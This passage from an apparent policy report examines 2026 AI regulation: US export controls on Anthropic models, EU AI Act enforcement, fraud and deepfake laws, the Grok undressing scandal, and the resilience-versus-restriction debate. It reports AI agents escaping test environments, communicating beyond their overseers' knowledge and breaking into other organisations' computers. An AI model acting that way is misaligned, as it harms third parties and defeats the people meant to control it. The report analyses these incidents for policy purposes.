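Accounts of what had changed differ in emphasis. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. Lutnick also said that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for testing model security.

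The settlement therefore combined a technical fix with a political agreement, and it is hard to tell which ended the ban. It is also unclear whether the ban prevented any crime. Anthropic later found no malicious hacking on either model, but it had built safeguards into Fable before the ban, so that finding doesn't show how much the government's intervention added.

### Do the rules reduce harm?

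There is no good evidence yet that rules for AI developers have reduced harm. California and New York have chosen to make companies' safety frameworks compulsory, but Bengio and colleagues found that the effectiveness of these frameworks was uncertain.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would accept or at what point they would pause development. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying each other. But the study graded documents, and a company with a vague document may still take good precautions.

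The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that the rules don't work well. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's code and published frameworks, yet their agents broke into other organisations' computers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the AI Office had no power to punish anyone when the worst attacks took place in June and July, and nobody knows how many incidents the companies' precautions prevented.

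No published study compares the amount of misuse or autonomous harm with and without any of these rules. Such a study would be difficult because a few companies develop most frontier models and sell them in many countries. If OpenAI improves its safeguards to comply with EU rules, its users in Brazil probably get the same safeguards, so Brazil can't serve as the unregulated comparison.

The enforcement record is short. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates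 the requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. A legal duty alone didn't get these 30 or more companies to comply, even with one of the simplest requirements and after a year's grace.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their precautions. So far it has only sent questions. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, it plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

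The AI Act allows much larger fines than California's SB 53. Its fines can reach 3% of a developer's annual sales, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Such a company takes in more than that every 15 minutes, so SB 53 probably depends more on embarrassment than on fines.

### The burden on lawful users

Critics of AI regulation say it penalises honest people for what criminals might do. The Fable case supports them. A security team that used the model to find flaws in its own software lost access to it for 18 days, although the team had done nothing wrong and its attackers could keep using other tools.

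The objection is much weaker against the laws now in force. Users don't lose anything directly when a company publishes a framework or reports an incident, and the revenue threshold exempts small developers from most of the paperwork. But a small company may also build a dangerous model, and California's legislature noted that it might need to pass further legislation if smaller developers came to pose catastrophic risks.

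### Models used only inside a company

Many rules apply when a company puts a model on the market, but the best-known autonomous attacks of 2026 began in tests. Some of the agents ran on models that the public couldn't use. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on sale.

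Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who interprets the rules more broadly. According to the official, the rules don't apply during testing, but they do once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the attacks could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. No court has ruled on either theory.

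Under both theories, the rules apply only after something has gone wrong. If the official's view prevails, the EU could fine OpenAI for an escape but could not have required it to secure the test beforehand.

The American state laws handle this better. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These rules would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's managers didn't know how much their agents were communicating and so couldn't have reported it.

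### Political discretion

A government that can block a model may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The Fable restriction came from a letter from one department, and the commerce secretary described the outcome in terms of American interests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. A company facing such limits has reason to stay on good terms with the administration, whether or not its models are safe.

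The executive order has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models cross it. There are also no public criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access, so a bank that the government left out would have no standard to appeal to.

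The Federation proposes that independent, publicly funded research centres assess the tests and that the government publish its criteria for partners. The centres would have no financial interest in the result because their contracts restrict work for others, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it would address the objection while keeping the review. The objection is to secret and improvised decisions, and a law with published thresholds and a right of appeal would leave officials less room for favouritism.

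Political pressure can also weaken enforcement. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, Soares reports. Campaigners therefore urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, thought that the first three to six months would influence enforcement for years. Four months after enforcement began, the Commission was still preparing its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

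### New bills and old laws

Members of the US Congress have proposed going much further than the states. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
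- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and allow the government to require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason.

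None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their supporters can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which may be more receptive. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

In the meantime, officials are using laws that don't specifically address frontier models. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

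A lawsuit can address harms far below SB 53's catastrophic thresholds and make a developer pay for the damage. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act provides compensation for victims. The RAISE Act explicitly gives individuals no right to sue under it, although it leaves duties under other laws in place.

Liability seems better suited to autonomous harm than to misuse. If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, the developer can argue that the fraudster is to blame, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to make that argument. When an agent attacks a company without instructions, there is no criminal to blame. The developer can still dispute whether it could have foreseen the attack, so California's claim that it was foreseeable matters.

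The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't depend on the size of a model or the number of casualties. For example, if a company promised customers that its agents couldn't leave a test environment while knowing that they had, the commission could pursue the false promise even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

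## How well do laws against AI fraud and sexual deepfakes work?

Measures against fraud can work. In Britain, losses to one common type of scam fell by about a fifth after banks had to start refunding victims, although some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Fraud controls mostly act on the payment, so they work whether or not the criminal used AI. Laws against sexual deepfakes are newer, and there is hardly any evidence yet of how much abuse they prevent. Controlling the AI tool matters more for sexual images than for fraud, because the harm can't be undone once other people have seen the picture.

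### How much fraud depends on AI?

Americans reported losses of almost $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. About 22,000 of the million complaints (2%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the losses (4%), according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI had never counted AI-related complaints separately before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

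The true share could be higher or lower. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims may not notice when a scammer uses a chatbot, so they can't report it. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam would have failed without it. Investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million, and in some of them the only AI may have been in the sales pitch, for example a claim that a nonexistent trading program used it.

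The two types of fraud that caused the largest losses in 2025, according to IC3, are both older than ChatGPT. Investment fraud came first with $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which someone poses as a manager or supplier by email and asks for a payment, came second with $3 billion. Chatbots can write such emails well, but criminals were already stealing billions this way without them.

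British figures don't count AI fraud separately. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, puts payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024. Of this, £576 million was authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. APP losses grew by 19%.

Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to criminals posing as chief executives fell to £5.6 million. These impersonation scams should have grown fastest if cloned voices had made the banks' defences useless. They might have declined further without AI, but AI hasn't reversed the trend. The growth came from fake investments, fake goods, false romances and advance fees, which all reached record levels.

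Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on the same period in 2025, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026). A Barclays survey found that 78% of British adults think AI has made scams more convincing. They may be right, but the survey doesn't show how much of the increase in losses AI caused.

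### From the tool to the victim

A voice-cloning scam passes through several companies. The criminal makes the voice with one company's software and calls the victim over another's network. The victim sends money from a bank, and it arrives at a second bank, often in the account of a "money mule" who passes it on. A sexual deepfake takes a shorter path, from an image tool to a website or a private chat. Different measures act at each stage:

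| Stage | Measures against fraud | Measures against sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Making the fake | Safeguards on voice and text tools | Safeguards on image tools, and bans on "nudification" apps |
| Reaching people | Checks on callers and advertisers | Duties on platforms to limit illegal images |
| Payment or publication | Name checks, warnings and delayed transfers | Removal after a victim's request |
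| Afterwards | Refunds, action against mule accounts, prosecution | Blocking of copies, prosecution |

### Checking the name on the account

Banks have had the most success against scams in which the victim intends to pay a real person or business. For example, a house buyer gets an email that seems to come from her solicitor and tries to send the deposit to the account number in it. A British service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name she enters with the name on the account and warns her if they differ.

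Scams of this kind caused just under a quarter of APP losses in 2025, down from more than half in 2020. The name check is probably one reason, but banks added other controls during those years, and the share fell partly because other scams grew.

Checking that the payee's name matches the account does little against a fake investment, because the victim enters the name of the company that is cheating him and the bank confirms it. UK Finance adds that victims who trust the company usually ignore warnings, and that these scams often begin with small payments that don't look suspicious.

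Criminals also adapt to the checks. When banks began sending one-time passcodes to confirm online card payments, fraudsters started persuading customers to read out the codes. Over a decade, the average loss per case of online and telephone card fraud still fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases more than doubled.

### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. Previously, banks had little financial reason to look for accounts that criminals used to receive stolen money. Britain is the only country with such a rule, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist.

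Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), is the best before-and-after study of any measure against these crimes. The consultants collected data from 19 firms that handle 95% of payments on Britain's main system for instant transfers, and compared 2023 with the first year of the rule, adjusting for the summer peak in fraud. Losses were about 21% lower after the rule, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell even more, from £181 to £116.

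The rule applied to every firm at once, so the consultants had no unaffected group for comparison and looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most stolen money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52 to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no progress. This is consistent with the rule having worked, since the worst firms had the most to lose.

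The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms with unusually bad figures in one year often move back towards the average in the next. But firms told the consultants that the rule had led them to tighten their controls, or to do so sooner, so it probably caused part of the fall, though nobody can say how much.

The banks dispute the result. In its reply to the study, UK Finance (2026) pointed to its own finding that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. But Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened, and included only those that victims reported within six months, while UK Finance counts them when a bank closes the claim. If someone paid a fake investment company in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025, the loss would appear in UK Finance's figure for 2025, even though the payment came before the rule.

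Each method has a weakness. UK Finance's method includes old scams, while Frontier Economics' misses victims who haven't yet realised they were cheated. The study therefore couldn't assess how the rule affected investment fraud, which causes the largest losses.

Losses to purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that don't exist, rose by 24% in the first half of 2026, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. Delays don't explain this increase, because buyers usually notice fairly soon that nothing has arrived, and the rule was already in force throughout both periods. UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments that the rule doesn't cover, but some of the early improvement may not have lasted.

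Some criminals may have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. It excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions, as Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains. APP losses on international payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

If displaced fraud explained that whole £39 million increase, the rule's net reduction would be about £34 million rather than £73 million. That is less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on extra prevention, claims handling and administration. Frontier Economics thinks £73 million is more likely to be an underestimate, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. This is plausible, but the consultants couldn't measure it.

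Refunds help victims even if they don't reduce crime. In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the losses the rule covers, according to the PSR (2026), which saw no sign that customers had become much less careful. But a refund only moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and the criminal keeps the money.

### Callers, adverts and police

Caller verification checks a call before the victim hears the scammer's story. In STIR/SHAKEN, the system American carriers use, the phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how far it can vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and the receiving company checks that signature. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but it doesn't check the voice, so a man who imitates a victim's grandson from a number registered in his own name would pass.

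Criminals can also get genuine numbers. In September 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating whether two providers, Vonage Business and Voxbone, had failed to stop scammers from misusing their numbers. The investigation doesn't show whether scam calls have become rarer, but preventing phone and text scams could avoid large losses. Only 16% of British APP cases in the first half of 2026 began by phone or text, but they caused 33% of the losses. Their average loss was more than three times as high as in cases that began online.

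More than half of APP cases begin online, where banks can't see the first contact. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a large platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. This is promising, but detecting more adverts doesn't necessarily save more money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked in September whether it should act against advertising practices that help spread impersonation scams (Newsroom America, 2026). The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

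The police figures mostly measure police activity. A specialist unit funded by British banks estimates that criminals would have stolen another £273 million in 2025 without its work, four times its estimate for 2024. Recorded losses still rose in 2025.

Some of the oldest methods have nothing to do with AI. In April 2025, staff at a British bank branch called the police about two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and come back for another £15,000. Officers arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers to the bank and were waiting outside in a van.

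### How many sexual images does AI add?

AI's share of child sexual abuse images is small but growing fast. The main British source of data is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such images online and gets them removed. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

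The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds that year, so fewer than 0.2% contained realistic AI-generated imagery, and nearly all of the reported material would exist without AI.

The AI-generated images depend more on AI than investment scams do, since a criminal can run a scam with a telephone. Faking a convincing video used to take skill and time, and IWF (2026) attributes the growth to tools that are easy to find and use. Without those tools, many of the fakes would probably never have existed.

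In October 2026 the charity said it had found more AI-generated abuse images in six months than in all of 2025. Some of the increase could come from better searching, but children are also reporting more fakes. Children made 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images to a British helpline in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

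### The Take It Down Act

The main American law against sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which also covers real intimate images.

The first part makes it a crime to knowingly publish such an image of someone without consent, or to threaten to do so. An AI-generated image counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real one, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to.

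The second part applies to websites and apps, and took effect on 19 May 2026. A student who finds a fake nude picture of herself on a video site can send the site a signed request that identifies the picture, states in good faith that she didn't consent and gives her contact details. The site then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. If it fails, she can complain to the FTC, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

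This gives victims a deadline backed by a penalty, which they didn't have before. But the student must first find the picture, then send a separate request to every site that shows it. A picture can also reach everyone at her school in much less than 48 hours.

Platforms could spare victims some of this work by using a "hash", a digital fingerprint that lets a computer detect copies of a known picture. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked companies to consider using hashes to keep removed images from reappearing. The text of the law doesn't require this. Hashes also can't be used to detect new fakes, which an AI tool can produce in seconds.

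The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from pictures of real people. It objects that the companies give victims no way to request removal. The Take It Down Act punishes publishing such an image or failing to remove it, but doesn't ban the tools. A company might therefore satisfy the 48-hour removal rule by adding a request form and keep selling the software.

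Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has gone beyond letters. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, published by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports the first seizures of website domains. Letters and seizures show that the Act is being enforced, but to judge whether it works, researchers would need to know whether platforms remove images faster than they did before May 2026 and whether fewer people become victims.

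### British offences

British criminal law covers more of the process. In England and Wales, it is an offence to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent. A 2025 law also made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, so people can be prosecuted even if the image is never posted online.

It has been illegal since the 1990s to make or possess realistic fake images of child abuse, even without sharing them. The number of AI-generated images has grown anyway. A law can help convict the people police catch, but it seems to do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught.

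In December 2025 the British government said it would also ban nudification tools themselves, aiming to act before there is an image to remove. Ofcom had already fined a nudification site, but for failing to check its users' ages, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). British and American regulators have both pursued such sites for conduct other than creating fake nudes. The EU's ban on such tools is too recent to have produced any results.

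### The Grok scandal

The largest test of these laws so far began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The group AI Forensics studied posts from the week around New Year and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. These figures include swimwear and don't show who had consented, so they aren't a count of victims.

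On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on illegal and harmful content online. X faced a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in severe cases a court could have blocked it in Britain. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* adds that X limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers and blocked such images in countries where they are illegal.

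The quick change suggests that pressure on the company worked, though it also faced a worldwide scandal and pressure from other regulators. The fix was also incomplete, as Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after users said the people in them hadn't consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

The formal process has been much slower. In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It can fine X only after it issues a provisional decision and gives the company a chance to respond. In its update, Ofcom listed changes to the product but didn't report how many fewer people were undressed in Grok's images as a result.

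The case also exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share on X, but Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of such images in the separate Grok app. After talks with Ofcom, the company behind Grok restricted images of real people in revealing clothes in the app as well. It did this without a formal ruling, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

The investigation is partly about whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it changed the service, which the Act requires before any significant change. A law against online abuse can therefore include the same kind of duty that critics object to in rules for AI developers.

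### Abroad, offline and in private

Many offenders and websites are outside the legal reach of the victim's country. The message board 4chan ignored two of Ofcom's formal requests for information. Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, but this is unlikely to change the mind of a company that has already decided not to answer. Other sites blocked British visitors instead of following the rules. That keeps people in Britain from seeing the images, but a British victim's picture may remain visible everywhere else.

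Enforcement across borders has some effect. Two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, began using hashes to detect images of child abuse after Ofcom raised concerns. Regulators can influence companies that want to keep British users, and international police work can reach some of the others. Fraud controls have an advantage because a bank in Leeds can stop a payment even if the scammer is in Cambodia.

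Freely available image tools are harder to regulate because people can run open-weight models at home without any company knowing. Even if a ban removes nudification apps from app stores and search results, people can still use the copies they already have.

Defenders of such bans can answer that most people won't go to this trouble. Image models that anyone could run at home had been available for years before the Grok scandal, but Grok made the abuse as easy as replying to a post, and it happened publicly. Removing the easy tools could therefore prevent a lot of casual abuse, even if committed offenders carry on. This is plausible, but there are no figures yet from before and after a ban to test it.

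Platforms can do less about sexual deepfakes sent in private messages. A boy can send a fake picture of a classmate to ten friends without posting it publicly. She may never learn that it exists, and if the app uses end-to-end encryption, the company can't search messages for copies. The Take It Down Act also leaves out email providers. The criminal offence still applies to the boy if he publishes the picture, but someone has to report him.

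### Removing lawful speech

Rules that make platforms remove abuse quickly can also lead them to remove things people have a right to publish. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform has two days to judge a request that may be mistaken or malicious. It risks a fine if it keeps an illegal image but faces no comparable penalty if it deletes a lawful one, so deleting is safer. A politician might, for example, use a false request to suppress a genuine news photograph.

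The law has some protection against wrongful removals. It covers only intimate images, excludes matters of public concern from the criminal offence for images of adults, and requires people to sign their removal requests. A wrongful removal is also usually easier to reverse than the spread of a sexual image. But a small website without lawyers may not study these distinctions before the deadline. Reliable figures on wrongful removals are lacking.

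In July 2026, Musk's AI company sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) condemns both the tools and Grok but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. This objection is to how Minnesota wrote its ban, and a narrower law could target tools that undress identifiable people without consent while leaving ordinary image editing alone. Courts would still have to decide where to draw the line between the two.

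### What could a safety institute have done?

A safety institute could have done little about most of this fraud. If every AI tool had refused to help fraudsters in 2025, the losses Americans reported would have fallen by at most about 4%, by the FBI's count. The actual reduction would have been smaller, since many of the criminals would have managed without AI. Banks and phone companies can also act against the fraud behind the other 96% of losses.

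An institute also could not have stopped fraudsters from using open-weight models, which produced almost all the useful answers in the British institute's fraud study. That institute's project with ElevenLabs on AI voices may be more relevant to impersonation, because a company that runs a voice tool on its own servers can check who uses it and for what.

An institute might have found the problem with Grok before the public did, if the company had agreed to a test. But ordinary users found it with a short request, which took no special skill. The case needed a body with the power to make the company act. Ofcom could threaten a large fine, while the institute can only advise. Neither could have deleted the copies of the images that people had already saved.

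The case for testing models is strongest for images of child abuse. Checking whether a model can produce them is difficult because a successful test creates an illegal image. Britain has announced measures to let approved AI companies and child-protection groups run these checks, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse material online*. The institute's plans for preventing such images could help these testers decide what to look for and how to fix the problems they find.

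The IWF, which works to get abuse images removed, also wants companies to test their models and add safeguards before release. Once a model is on an offender's computer, the charity can only look for the images he shares.

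## Can stronger defences replace limits on powerful models?

Stronger defences can't yet replace limits on powerful models, mainly because many of those defences don't exist. Limiting who can use a model currently delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about four to seven months, which helps only if defenders use the time to repair weaknesses. In 2026, AI found flaws in open-source software much faster than people repaired them, and few hospitals and schools got help. Limits matter more in biology, where some harm can't be undone.

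### The case for resilience

A bank can stop a fraudulent payment whichever tool the fraudster used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to rely on the same kind of defence against hacking and biological attacks. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to determine the purpose of a request.

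Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to trick people into giving away passwords. The criminal searches social media for a company's employees, picks out those who reveal a lot about themselves, writes each a persuasive email, and uses the passwords they send back. If a model is asked only to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether it is for an advertising campaign or a theft. Much more information about the user would make the purpose clearer, but attackers could steal that personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives: email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and staff training.

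This argument is convincing for a single request, but a developer can see many requests from one account, and together they can reveal a purpose that no single request does. The argument is also weaker in biology, where dangerous questions have fewer innocent uses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse hinders casual offenders, but they doubt that it can stop determined ones.

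They also object to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. Such policies rely on a single barrier, so if someone steals a model's parameters or finds a much cheaper way to train one, everyone loses the protection at once. Resilience is spread across society, so a hospital with good backups still has them after a model leaks. Restrictions can also deprive defenders of the AI they use to find flaws in their own systems, while a well-funded attacker trains its own model.

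Some people who favour resilience still see a need for limits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an early paper on the idea, calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do. Toner's view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. She thinks making good use of the time before a dangerous ability spreads is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

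### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the "normal technology" essay but doubts its conclusions about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees that AI's effects on employment have so far looked like those of earlier inventions. But Thompson points out that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. AI models acquire abilities that even their developers didn't foresee, so they could become dangerous in one field after another. Thompson thinks this may justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

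Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They complain that Thompson doesn't say which regulations these would be, and they offer three signs of an extraordinary measure:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a milder alternative exists.
- It restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
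- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure that shows more of these signs should have a stronger justification. The American ban on Fable in June 2026 arguably showed all three. Voluntary testing before release shows few of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it could give defenders more time to prepare if done well. Their objection therefore applies to licences and bans, and hardly at all to the work that safety institutes do now.

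They also think society has absorbed similar shocks before. Fuzzers feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders gained from them because defenders know their own systems better than an intruder does.

The comparison has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early internet years were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites and search engines. Also, a fuzzer finds flaws but usually leaves a person to turn them into working attacks, whereas the newest models can do both. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) describes a test by Berkeley researchers in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws.

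Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities is harder to answer, because many defences have to address a particular danger, although some, such as backups, help against almost any attack. People won't protect water pumps from a model if they don't expect it to be good at attacking them. Testing new models can reveal such an ability before criminals discover it, so resilience depends partly on the kind of testing that safety institutes do.

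Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they consider the US federal government bad at all of these. A ban needs only a decision by the executive branch, and it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying. Better defences would work better than bans in principle, but they can't protect people if governments are unable to organise them.

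### How much time does a restriction buy?

A limit on the best closed models works only until an open-weight model matches them.

In December 2025, AISI put the gap at four to eight months. More recent estimates are similar:

- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability, according to the research group Epoch AI.
- In August 2026, AISI put the gap at four to seven months in an analysis of hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
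- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

This gap determines how long an adaptation buffer a restriction can provide. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public. With a gap of six to seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would be expected between early October and early November. This forecast was fairly accurate. By mid-October GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of the best closed models of March or April, although this doesn't prove that it could do everything Mythos Preview could.

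Six months can be enough to fix a flaw, but only if nobody wastes time. Software makers conventionally have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. Users then have to install the repair. A Red Hat manager quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* estimates that this kind of work takes the largest American companies more than 40 days on average for a critical flaw. The two steps together take about 130 days, or a little over four months. If nobody checks the report for the first three months, the total rises to more than seven months, and the flaw is still open when the six-month buffer ends.

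The buffer can also end early if a thief copies a closed model or a rival company releases a comparable one with weak safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months.

The government review in the US executive order lasts at most 30 days, much shorter than the buffer. At a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE said 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not to build up defences against them.

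*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted model access with a quarantine. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and its vaccines were less effective than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. A restriction on AI could fail in the same way if defenders put off repairs while it lasts. It also has immediate drawbacks, because honest users have to wait for a useful product and outsiders can't check whether the model is as dangerous as its developer claims.

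### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. It withheld the model from the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

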